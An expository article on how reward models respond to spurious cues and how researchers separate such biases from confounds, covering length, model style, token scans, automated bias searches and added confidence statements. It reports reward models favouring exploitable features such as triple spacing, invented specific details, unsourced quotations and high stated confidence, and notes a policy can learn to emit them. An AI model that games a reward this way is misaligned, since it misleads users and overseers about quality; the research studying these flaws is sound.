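# Spurious features and confounds in reward model evaluation

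## What a reward model scores, and when a feature is spurious

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score that should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use these scores because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant, the score is used in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every response.

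A reward model's score can change with the length of a response, bullet points, a closing line such as "Confidence: 9", or the wording of a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), even when the quality of the response stays the same. Researchers can detect such effects in several ways, but what they can prove with each method depends partly on how the score is produced.

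### From preference pairs to scores

Training starts with comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The preferred response is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and together they form a preference pair. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways of collecting these pairs. Some interfaces offer a five-step scale with a tie in the middle, and others an eight-step scale without ties, but developers commonly keep only the direction of the preference for training. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, uses ratings of single responses to pair the best-rated response to each prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Many teams use another language model instead of a person as the labeller, and in mathematics a program can check the answer.

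"Chosen" means only that a labeller preferred the response to the alternative shown; both may be wrong. Lambert mentions that labellers also tend to favour long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and to judge a response by its opening.

The reward model itself is usually an existing language model with a small addition. Developers feed it the prompt and the response, take the vector of internal activations at the last token (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and multiply that vector by a set of learned weights to get one number. To fit the weights they need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

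P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Training then adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all preference pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's. The loss has no term for quality, so if chosen responses in the training pairs tend to be longer, a network can lower its loss by giving length a positive weight, even if no labeller cared about length.

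A surface feature can change which of two responses a reward model ranks higher. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The margin is 1.0, so the model predicts a 73% probability that a labeller prefers A. Suppose also that the line "Confidence: 9" adds 1.5 points to any response. Adding it to B raises B's score to 2.5, which changes the margin to −0.5 and lowers the probability to 38%. B now ranks higher, although its answer is the same. Adding the line to A as well restores the margin to 1.0. If A had started three points ahead, adding the line only to B would have cut the probability from 95% to 82% without changing the order.

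Only score differences between responses to the same prompt carry information. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves every probability the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Training data of this kind cannot fix a zero point for each prompt, so a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax law is no evidence that the poem is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons are meaningful only between items that similar training comparisons connect. The quantity to watch when measuring bias is therefore the margin between responses to the same prompt. A new system prompt that raises every response's score by two points does not change their ranking.

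### Where the scores go

The best-known use of a reward model is policy training. A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, which needs no training, a language model writes N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by score, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues note in *RewardBench 2* (2025), and they can rank two finished language models by giving both the same prompts and comparing their average scores.

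A cue that adds 1.5 points to a response's score decides the outcome of best-of-N whenever the response that carries it would otherwise trail the leader by less than 1.5 points. The cue is a bigger problem in policy training, because the policy can learn to produce it in every response, and adding a line of text is much easier than getting more answers right.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a language model on preference pairs directly. A model of this kind still implies a reward:

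r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, normally the model before training, and β is a fixed constant. The formula comes from working backwards. When RLHF penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref times e^(r/β), and solving for r yields the expression above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in every margin. Researchers can therefore test a DPO model for bias as they would any reward model.

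But they should not assume that the answers carry over. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback from the same six language models. The implicit ones tended to rank responses less accurately when the test responses were worded differently or written in another language, which Razin and colleagues attribute to a heavier reliance on particular tokens. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better.

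### Cues, confounds and four separate claims

A cue is a surface feature that an experimenter can add, remove or vary, such as a hedge, bold text or a stated confidence. A feature is spurious if it changes the score but, with everything else fixed, does not change the quality being judged. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) similarly describes spurious factors as those that do not causally influence the true reward, with length and style as the standard examples. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the term relative to an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used as a test. Reward bias is a reward model's systematic response to a spurious feature. A confound is something that varies with the cue and could produce the measured difference by itself.

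Discussions of reward bias often conflate four claims that need different evidence: that scores correlate with a cue, that the cue causes scores to change, that the change is an error, and that the reward model learned the error from particular data.

Responses ending in "Confidence: 9" may score higher on average than responses ending in "Confidence: 4" even if the reward model is unbiased. If the language model that wrote the responses states high confidence mostly when it is right, then correctness is a confound, and the reward model may be scoring correctness alone. Confounds can also hide an effect. A cue may raise the score of every response that contains it and still correlate with low scores, because weak responses contain it more often.

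To show that the cue causes the change in score, an experimenter has to change only the number after "Confidence:" and score both versions of the response. If the scores differ, the edit caused the difference. Changing one digit leaves the rest of the response intact, but asking a language model to rewrite a response "in a more confident tone" may also change its length or facts, so a difference in score may not be due to tone.

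A causal effect is still not an error. Calling it one requires a standard of quality from outside the reward model, and for some cues the right standard is far from obvious. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set one out for hedging. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for an added expression of uncertainty. For a reward model that is capable at the task, they hold that the scores should obey

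r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

By this standard, a reward model may score a correct answer lower for hedging. It errs if the hedge drops the correct answer below an incorrect one, or if a wrong answer scores higher without a hedge than with one. Hedging is therefore not simply a spurious feature, since it should raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a right one only slightly. Fein and colleagues similarly allow scores to depend on length, as long as wordiness never lifts an incorrect answer above a correct one.

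Human judgement is the other common standard, but people disagree, and Bradley-Terry training assumes a single underlying reward for everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this assumption can fail. Preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. And when labellers differ in taste, pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover who wanted what. If half the labellers like bullet points and half dislike them, the reward model still gives a bulleted answer a single score, and whether that score is an error depends on whose taste counts.

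The claim about origin is the hardest to support. A matching pattern in the preference pairs does not show that they caused a reward model's bias, because the model began as a language model that already had associations. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of openly available language models. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on the two bases and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. The preference pairs cannot explain a difference between two models that both learned from them. Tying a bias to particular data therefore requires retraining with that data changed and comparing the results.

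### Why high accuracy can hide a large bias

Reward models are usually evaluated by their accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used one, is a collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Ties count as half, so random guessing gives 50% on average.

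Malik and colleagues made the task harder in the successor, RewardBench 2. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The final score is the average across six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether the model rates every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The best reward model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 84.1%.

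Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and results on other tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The benchmark score predicted the results of policy training much less well. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top-scoring reward models gave poor results when the policy came from a different base model. The researchers describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

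A simpler reason that accuracy is poor at detecting bias is that it depends only on the order of the scores. The 1.5-point bonus in the earlier example doesn't change the ranking of a pair whose margin exceeds 1.5, or of a pair in which both responses have the cue or neither does. Policy training also depends on the size of the scores, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

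A bias can even raise accuracy if its cue correlates with the correct label. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. In the focus domain, the features that marked rejected responses were mainly length and formatting. In the safety domain, apologetic refusals separated the labels with an odds ratio of 161, so a reward model that did little more than respond to apologies could earn some of the points there. The search found no such feature in precise instruction following, though there may be signals it could not express.

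The most direct evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested the same Skywork model that leads the RewardBench 2 table. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of correct answers and compared these with unhedged incorrect answers. The hedge lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 27.1 percentage points across four sets of questions. On multiple-choice versions of grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. They then removed from the model's activations the direction that separates hedged from direct answers. This reduced the penalty to 0.8 points but barely changed accuracy on RewardBench 2, which went from 89.4% to 89.3%. Their baseline is higher than the 84.1% in the benchmark's own table, so the before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the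 absolute figures.

The same study tested a second Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B. After the same kind of edit, the average gap between its chosen and rejected scores fell from 10.68 to 7.64, but its accuracy barely changed, rising from 85.4% to 86.0%.

Accuracy is more informative when style doesn't reveal which response in a test pair is better. RM-Bench, another benchmark, has a hard setting that controls for style, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models drop to nearly random accuracy on it. Building such a test requires knowing in advance which cue to control for.

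## Finding candidate biases by correlation, token scans and automated search

The simplest way to look for a bias is to collect scored responses, split them by whether they have some attribute, and subtract the averages:

naive estimate = mean score with the attribute − mean score without it

A naive estimate of how much a reward model favors an attribute is the difference in average score between existing responses with and without it. This requires no new responses or access to the model's internals, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for tidy formatting and nothing for confidence, and 80% of confident responses are tidy but only 30% of hedged ones are. Confident responses then earn an average of 1.6 points for tidiness, and hedged responses earn 0.6. The naive estimate for confidence is therefore 1.0 point, even though the model adds nothing for it.

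When the two effects simply add up, the general formula is

naive estimate = effect of the attribute + effect of the confound × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the share of responses that have the confound among those with the attribute, and p₀ is the same share among those without it. Here the second term is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0. Collecting more responses of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it settles on 1.0 instead of zero. The error can also hide a bias. If confidence really cost a response one point, the same mixture of responses would give a naive estimate of exactly zero.

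A researcher who has recorded which responses are tidy can compare confident and hedged responses separately within the tidy and untidy groups, a method statisticians call stratification. In the example, both comparisons find a difference of zero. Stratification works only for confounds that somebody thought to record, and correctness and depth are harder to record than tidiness.

The prompt can also be a confound, since scores for different prompts have no common zero point. If poems happen to score higher than answers about tax law and also contain more exclamation marks, averaging over all prompts will make it look as if exclamation marks raise the score. Comparing only responses to the same prompt avoids this.

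### Length

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three public preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, labelled by people), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences). Within batches of responses, the linear correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

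These correlations are large, but Singhal and colleagues point out that longer answers may also be more informative. To examine where a policy's higher scores came from after PPO training, they sorted responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score rose within each group. The within-group gain was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD therefore accompanied a shift towards longer responses. This calculation doesn't show whether the reward model gave higher scores because of the extra words themselves or because of what they conveyed.

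Length and score are less strongly correlated in at least some newer reward models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.611 for an older reward model built on DeBERTa, and 0.267 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A model with a positive correlation across a benchmark can still penalise wordiness on some of the tasks where this matters. Fein and colleagues give the same Skywork model as an example of overcorrection, because in their tests on grade-school mathematics such models could score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

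The pooled figures are also a poor guide to choices between responses to one prompt. Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the correlation separately for every prompt. Its average magnitude across five reward models was only 0.10. These prompts were not the ones in RewardBench 2, which may explain part of the gap between 0.10 and the pooled figures. The within-prompt figure is still the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which selects among responses to the same prompt.

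Another correlational check is whether a reward model's accuracy depends on which response is longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) divided RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred response was the longer or the shorter one. The reward model FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. A smaller reward model, GRM, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same two groups, and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% and 95.7%. If the second group were simply harder, the other two models' accuracy would probably have suffered too, so the comparison makes a length bias in FsfairX more plausible. The gap could also come from some other property of the shorter preferred responses that only FsfairX handles badly.

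The same check is much less useful for bold text. When the preferred response had less bold text, GRM scored 100% and the other two models 66.67%, which suggests that this group contained only a few pairs.

### Writing style and the origin of the data

Length is easy to count, but a reward model could also respond to the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues looked for this with a measure based on probability. They took a language model m and computed how probable it finds each response, as a logarithm divided by the response's length in bytes:

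s_m(y | x) = ln P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

A high value does not yet indicate m's own style, because plain, predictable text is probable under every language model. They therefore subtracted the median of the same quantity over a panel of nine other language models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

A response with a high Δs_m is unusually probable under m in particular. Fein and colleagues computed Δs_m for ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 4,800 responses written by 24 language models, and correlated it with the scores of five reward models. The average size of the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in score ranks associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for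 the individual models with the largest correlations.

Fein and colleagues conclude that the scores are contaminated by model-specific style, but quality is still a possible confound. The subtraction removes general predictability, but if one language model assigns relatively high probability to accurate answers, its Δs will still correlate with the scores of an unbiased reward model. The correlations remained significant when the team changed the panel or the normalisation, but significance doesn't rule out this confound, and with 4,800 independent responses even a correlation of 0.03 would pass the usual threshold.

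Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, come at the question from the training data. They trained the same reward model 25 times on random subsets of a dataset, arranged so that each preference pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. For every pair they then calculated

memorisation = average probability given to the user's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

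A large value means the reward model gets the pair right mainly because it has seen that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict this value from features of the pair, including 84 automatic annotations of each response, and measured how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

One of their datasets, PRISM, has responses from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was among the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned which language models' responses users tend to choose. When a user went against that pattern, performance fell sharply on pairs outside the training data but only moderately on training pairs, so the reward models seem to have memorised these exceptions. Similarly, they did well on unseen pairs in which the user chose the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise many pairs in which the user chose the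 simpler one.

In the second dataset, Community, every set of alternatives comes from a single language model, so the reward models cannot rely on model identity. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Almost all of these users joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret the result as the reward models memorising how the dataset was collected. They found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or topics. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data cannot separate their effects.

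Because the subsets were random, the difference between seen and unseen pairs is a causal effect of including a user's data in training, since all of a user's pairs were included or excluded together. The link between that effect and model identity or recruitment wave is only an association, as Verhoeven and colleagues state. Their network explained 39% of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community. Model identity is also correlated with answer quality, because some of the 21 language models write better answers.

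### Scoring every possible token

All these correlations depend on which responses are in the sample. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this for ten public reward models and sorted each model's tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

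Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The top tokens for the one built on Gemma 2 were "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", a recently coined word for the realisation that every stranger's life is as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words for violent crimes, while the Llama-based model's were mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. "Homosexuals" ranked next to last in the Llama-based model's vocabulary.

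Most nouns are poor answers to the question, so a low score alone isn't an error. For an outside standard, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people compared thousands of things, people and concepts in pairs. "Black people" ranked around 200th on the website, but around 6,600th on average across the reward models. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the rejected responses of training data, but the scan cannot test this.

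They also compared scores with how common each word is in English. Common words tended to score higher, but positive words are more common, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. The association remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, in two for "best thing" and in eight for "worst thing". This result is also correlational, and common words may score higher simply because they are more natural answers. The token rankings also appeared to depend slightly on the base model, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* investigated with controlled training.

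A token scan establishes cause in a narrow sense. The prompt is fixed and the response is a single token, so if replacing "love" with "freedom" changes the score, the replacement caused the change. But the two words differ in meaning, spelling and frequency, and the scan cannot show which of these differences matters.

A one-token response is also unlike normal input. Reward models train on comparisons between whole responses, usually sentences or paragraphs. Few if any of those responses are just half a word or a scrap of code, so the score for such a response is an extrapolation. In a real answer, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. For example, a helpful reply to a victim of a violent crime may need to name the crime, even though the same word would be a bad answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

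Christian and colleagues searched for longer responses using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For the same question, it found a three-token response containing "LIFE" that scored 9.4 on the Gemma-based model, about twice the best single token's 4.6. Many of the best long responses were ungrammatical, so a language model would be unlikely to write them unless trained to.

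### Searching for unnamed biases

Tests for length or style bias require the researcher to suspect the cue in advance. Several newer methods use a language model to propose the cues.

*UNMASK* describes a search that applies this idea to datasets. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a small program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether a response has more than a certain number of list items. The programs then run on the whole dataset. The search keeps a pattern if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

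The search also found patterns that predicted the label in three domains of RewardBench 2 besides focus and safety. In the ties domain, length predicted the label with an odds ratio of 2.0, meaning that the odds of the label doubled when the pattern was present. A teacherly opening predicted the label in mathematics, and Markdown headers predicted it in factuality. In precise instruction following, the search found no predictive pattern among the 95 candidates.

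This analysis did not use a reward model to score anything, so the results show where a reward model could earn points with a shortcut, not whether any reward model does. *UNMASK* provides good evidence that a classifier can ignore a shortcut that is present in the data. In a well-known dataset where a classifier has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the search validated ten patterns. The researchers then edited each pattern out of the text and measured how the predictions changed. Of two standard classifiers, BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it had an odds ratio of 10.

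Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search the reward model itself. They count an attribute as a bias if it satisfies two conditions:

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

R(A) is the average change in the reward model's score when attribute A is added to a response. J(A) is how often a strong language model, acting as judge, picks the version with the attribute over the version without it. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the score but the judge usually picks the version without it.

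The search starts with prompts on one topic and responses from several language models. The researchers give a language model the responses and their scores, and it suggests attributes that are more common among the high-scoring ones. They don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then repeat ones already known from the literature. Another language model then rewrites responses to add or remove each attribute, and the researchers measure R and J on the resulting pairs. They keep the attributes with the best combinations of high R and low J, ask a language model for variations on them, and test again.

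The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model at the top of the RewardBench 2 table. The strangest discovery was that, on questions about politics, it gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. A typing error in one sampled response had led to the suggestion that the model favours spelling mistakes, but R for that was −0.40. The search then tried repeated words, where R fell to −0.76, and extra spacing, where it rose to 0.91. Triple spaces came last, with an R of 0.41 and a J of only 0.03. The effect appeared on many conversational topics but not all.

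For questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model favours a brief quotation from a named official, given without a source. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern and wrote their own attribute, specific made-up details that are not obviously false. Adding such details raised scores by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. The attribute a search returns may therefore describe only one instance of a bias, or something correlated with it.

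Searching topic by topic matters because a bias may exist only for some prompts. List formatting changed the score by 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases, such as a bonus for bulleted lists, and checked whether the first step suggested them. It often did, even when noise outweighed the bonus, as long as a fair share of the responses had the attribute and the rest did not. This step can't find an attribute that no sampled response has; only a later variation might.

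The definition also makes the judge the standard of quality, and this affects which findings count as errors. Wang and colleagues kept only candidates they considered undesirable to people, but the final list includes suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing the user distress, and giving short explanations of technical terms. These could well be good advice and good writing in some conversations, while triple spacing is a far clearer error.

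*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pair of responses that a reward model has scored. An explainer, which is a language model, proposes behaviours that might explain the difference in scores. To test each proposal, a language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The explainer is then trained with DPO, using proposals that pass both tests as the chosen examples and failed proposals as the rejected ones.

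Using both tests catches an error that one alone could miss. If the rewriting model also improves the prose whenever it edits a response, the score may rise after every edit. An irrelevant behaviour then passes the addition test but fails the removal test. Length can still confound both tests, because adding a behaviour usually lengthens a response and removing it usually shortens it. Other side effects of rewriting need separate corrections.

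For the reward model FsfairX, 35.6% of the proposals from GPT-4o, a baseline not trained for this task, passed both tests. The best trained explainer reached 48.4% for FsfairX and 41.4% for a small Skywork reward model. The best result for a third reward model was 45.3%. More than half of the trained explainers' plausible explanations therefore failed. Passing is also weak evidence for any single proposal. If a pass requires only a change in the right direction, and an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower a score, then a quarter of irrelevant proposals will pass both tests by luck.

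He et al. treat a confirmed behaviour as a possible bias only if it also seems unrelated to real quality. The add-and-remove test can't show whether it is unrelated, because including a correct fact would also pass the test.

### Multiple testing and fresh data

A search that tests many candidate biases will produce some false positives. Suppose a researcher tests 95 patterns, none with any real association, and accepts results with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real association.) On average, almost five patterns will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^95, or over 99%.

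The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with 95 tests a pattern is accepted only if its original p-value is below about 0.0005. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but misses weaker biases. *UNMASK* uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%.

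Both corrections need an accurate count of the tests, which is hard to give for an adaptive search. Triple spacing, for example, was the fourth wording in its line, and the earlier results determined which wording came next. Selection also inflates the estimates. If 100 cues have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points, the largest estimate, which is the one a search will report, will average about 0.5 points.

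A researcher can solve both problems by fixing the list of candidates and then testing each one on prompts that were not used in the search. Wang and colleagues did this in two stages. They first tested the surviving attributes on held-out prompts with a Bonferroni correction, using three rewriting models, and removed duplicates by hand. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They then tested the 17 on another unseen set of prompts, and 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

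The other seven may still be real, because the last test was stricter. It used a threshold of 0.01 and considered whether an effect held across rewriting models. For example, ending a response with "Hope this helps!" raised the score significantly, but the evidence that the judge disliked it was too weak. Triple spacing and the unsourced quotation both passed.

This kind of confirmation protects against chance but not against confounds. In the example at the start of this section, a second sample of responses with the same correlation between tidiness and confidence would again give an estimate of 1.0. To remove that correlation, an experimenter has to choose which responses state high confidence instead of using the responses as sampled.

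## Adding a confidence statement to an unchanged response

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that language models state higher confidence after RLHF than before it, and they suspected a bias in the reward models. To test for one, they added a closing line such as "Confidence: 8" to existing responses and compared the reward scores for different numbers. Because they chose the numbers themselves, the stated confidence did not depend on the quality of the response.

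The responses came from the 2,985 preference pairs in RewardBench. Before each question, Leng and colleagues placed a confidence-query prompt, with instructions to answer and then rate "your confidence in the accuracy or helpfulness of your response" from 0 to 10. The prompt also shows the expected format, which must include the word "Confidence:". They included the prompt to help the reward model interpret the number, since a 3 alone could be out of 3 or out of 100. For reward models that don't accept system prompts, they put the same text at the start of the user's message.

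They then added the confidence line, using a random whole number from 7 to 10 as the high number and one from 0 to 3 as the low number. The experiment never used 4, 5 or 6, so it can show a difference between the two ends of the scale but not whether scores rise steadily in between.

### The four comparisons

The answer-only comparison uses unmodified RewardBench, with no confidence-query prompt or confidence number. It measures how often the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

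The confidence-reversed comparison adds the prompt and gives the chosen response a low confidence score and the rejected response a high one. A reward model whose rewards didn't depend on the score would rank the pairs about as accurately as before. If the reward depended only on the score and increased with it, the model would rank every rejected response above the chosen one.

The two responses in these pairs still differ in many ways besides the confidence score. Leng and colleagues mention length, tone and correctness, and add that the differences are usually pronounced. They therefore also compared each response with itself. One comparison pairs a chosen response that has a high score with the same response that has a low score, and the last does the same for a rejected response.

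Leng and colleagues report how many pairs each side won. The table gives these counts as percentages for six of the 15 reward models they tested, leaving out the few pairs that neither side won.

| Reward model | Answer only: chosen response wins | Confidence reversed: chosen response wins | Same chosen response: high number wins | Same rejected response: high number wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
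| FsfairX | 87% | 35% | 96% | 87% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 48% | 91% | 82% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 92% | 61% | 95% | 83% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| UltraRM-13B | 68% | 66% | 56% | 55% |

All 15 reward models tended to score a response higher when it stated high confidence than when it stated low confidence, but the strength of this tendency varied widely. With rejected responses, UltraRM scored the high-confidence version higher 55% of the time, while Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, which Leng and colleagues later retrained, did so 94% of the time. The Skywork model in the table is from an earlier generation than the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 table.

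Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a DPO model, so its score is an implicit reward, and here the comparison has a simple meaning. The probability of a response followed by a number is the probability of the response multiplied by the probability of the number given that response. The response's own contribution is the same in both versions and cancels, which leaves

r(x, y + high) − r(x, y + low) = β ln [π(high | x, y) / π_ref(high | x, y)] − β ln [π(low | x, y) / π_ref(low | x, y)]

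The high number wins if training multiplied its probability by more than it multiplied the low number's. For Tulu, the high number won on 59% of the rejected responses.

### What the identical response rules out

The two versions of a response have the same facts, the same reasoning and the same formatting. If one scores higher, none of these can be the reason. Suppose that a response's score is the sum of three parts:

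score = quality part + style part + part due to the number

Subtracting the low-number version's score from the high-number version's score removes the parts due to quality and style, even if no one has measured them. In the earlier example of tidy, confident responses, this comparison would give exactly zero instead of 1.0.

If each response appeared once with a randomly chosen confidence number, tidy and untidy responses would receive high numbers equally often on average, but a small sample could still be unbalanced. Leng and colleagues avoid this risk by scoring every response with both a high and a low number. They use randomisation only to vary the number within each range, so that the result doesn't depend on a single numeral such as 9.

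A small difference in length remains because "10", which makes up about a quarter of the high numbers, has one more digit than any of the low ones. A team could check for this by dropping 10 from the range. The number can also fit one response better than another. For example, a 1 looks strange after a confidently worded answer. The subtraction does not cancel this interaction, which is part of the number's effect on the score.

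The confidence-reversed comparison is less protected against confounds because its two responses differ in content. It is informative only alongside the answer-only comparison, and Leng and colleagues changed three things between the two. They added the prompt, added a confidence line to both responses, and gave the two lines different numbers. Some of ArmoRM's drop in accuracy from 92% to 41% could therefore come from the prompt or the presence of the line. A better baseline would keep the prompt and give both responses the same number, such as "Confidence: 8". Any further loss of accuracy in the reversed comparison would then come from the difference between the numbers.

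Chance is easier to deal with. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the statistical uncertainty comes only from the choice of responses and numbers. Suppose a team compares 200 responses with themselves and the high number wins 150 times. The rate is p = 150/200 = 75%, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.031

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which gives 75% plus or minus 6 percentage points. A reward model with no tendency either way would give about 50%, so chance is a very poor explanation for the 75%. With nearly 3,000 responses, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 2 points or less, and even UltraRM's 55% is clearly above 50%. The interval applies only to similar responses with the same prompt and the same kind of added line. Rewording the prompt could change the rate by more than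 2 points.

### When a preference for high confidence is an error

The experiment establishes that the number changes the score. Whether the change is an error depends on the response.

If a response is accurate and helpful, "Confidence: 9" describes it fairly and "Confidence: 2" does not, so a reward model that scores the version with the 9 higher may be doing what it should. ArmoRM scored the version with the high number higher for 97% of chosen responses. This figure alone would not be evidence of a fault, because a perfect reward model might do the same.

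If a response is wrong, stating a low confidence number is more honest than stating a high one, and it does less harm because it warns the reader. By Fein and colleagues' standard for hedging, a wrong answer should score at least as high with an expression of uncertainty as without one. The main evidence for a bias therefore comes from rejected responses, which ArmoRM still scored higher with the high number 87% of the time.

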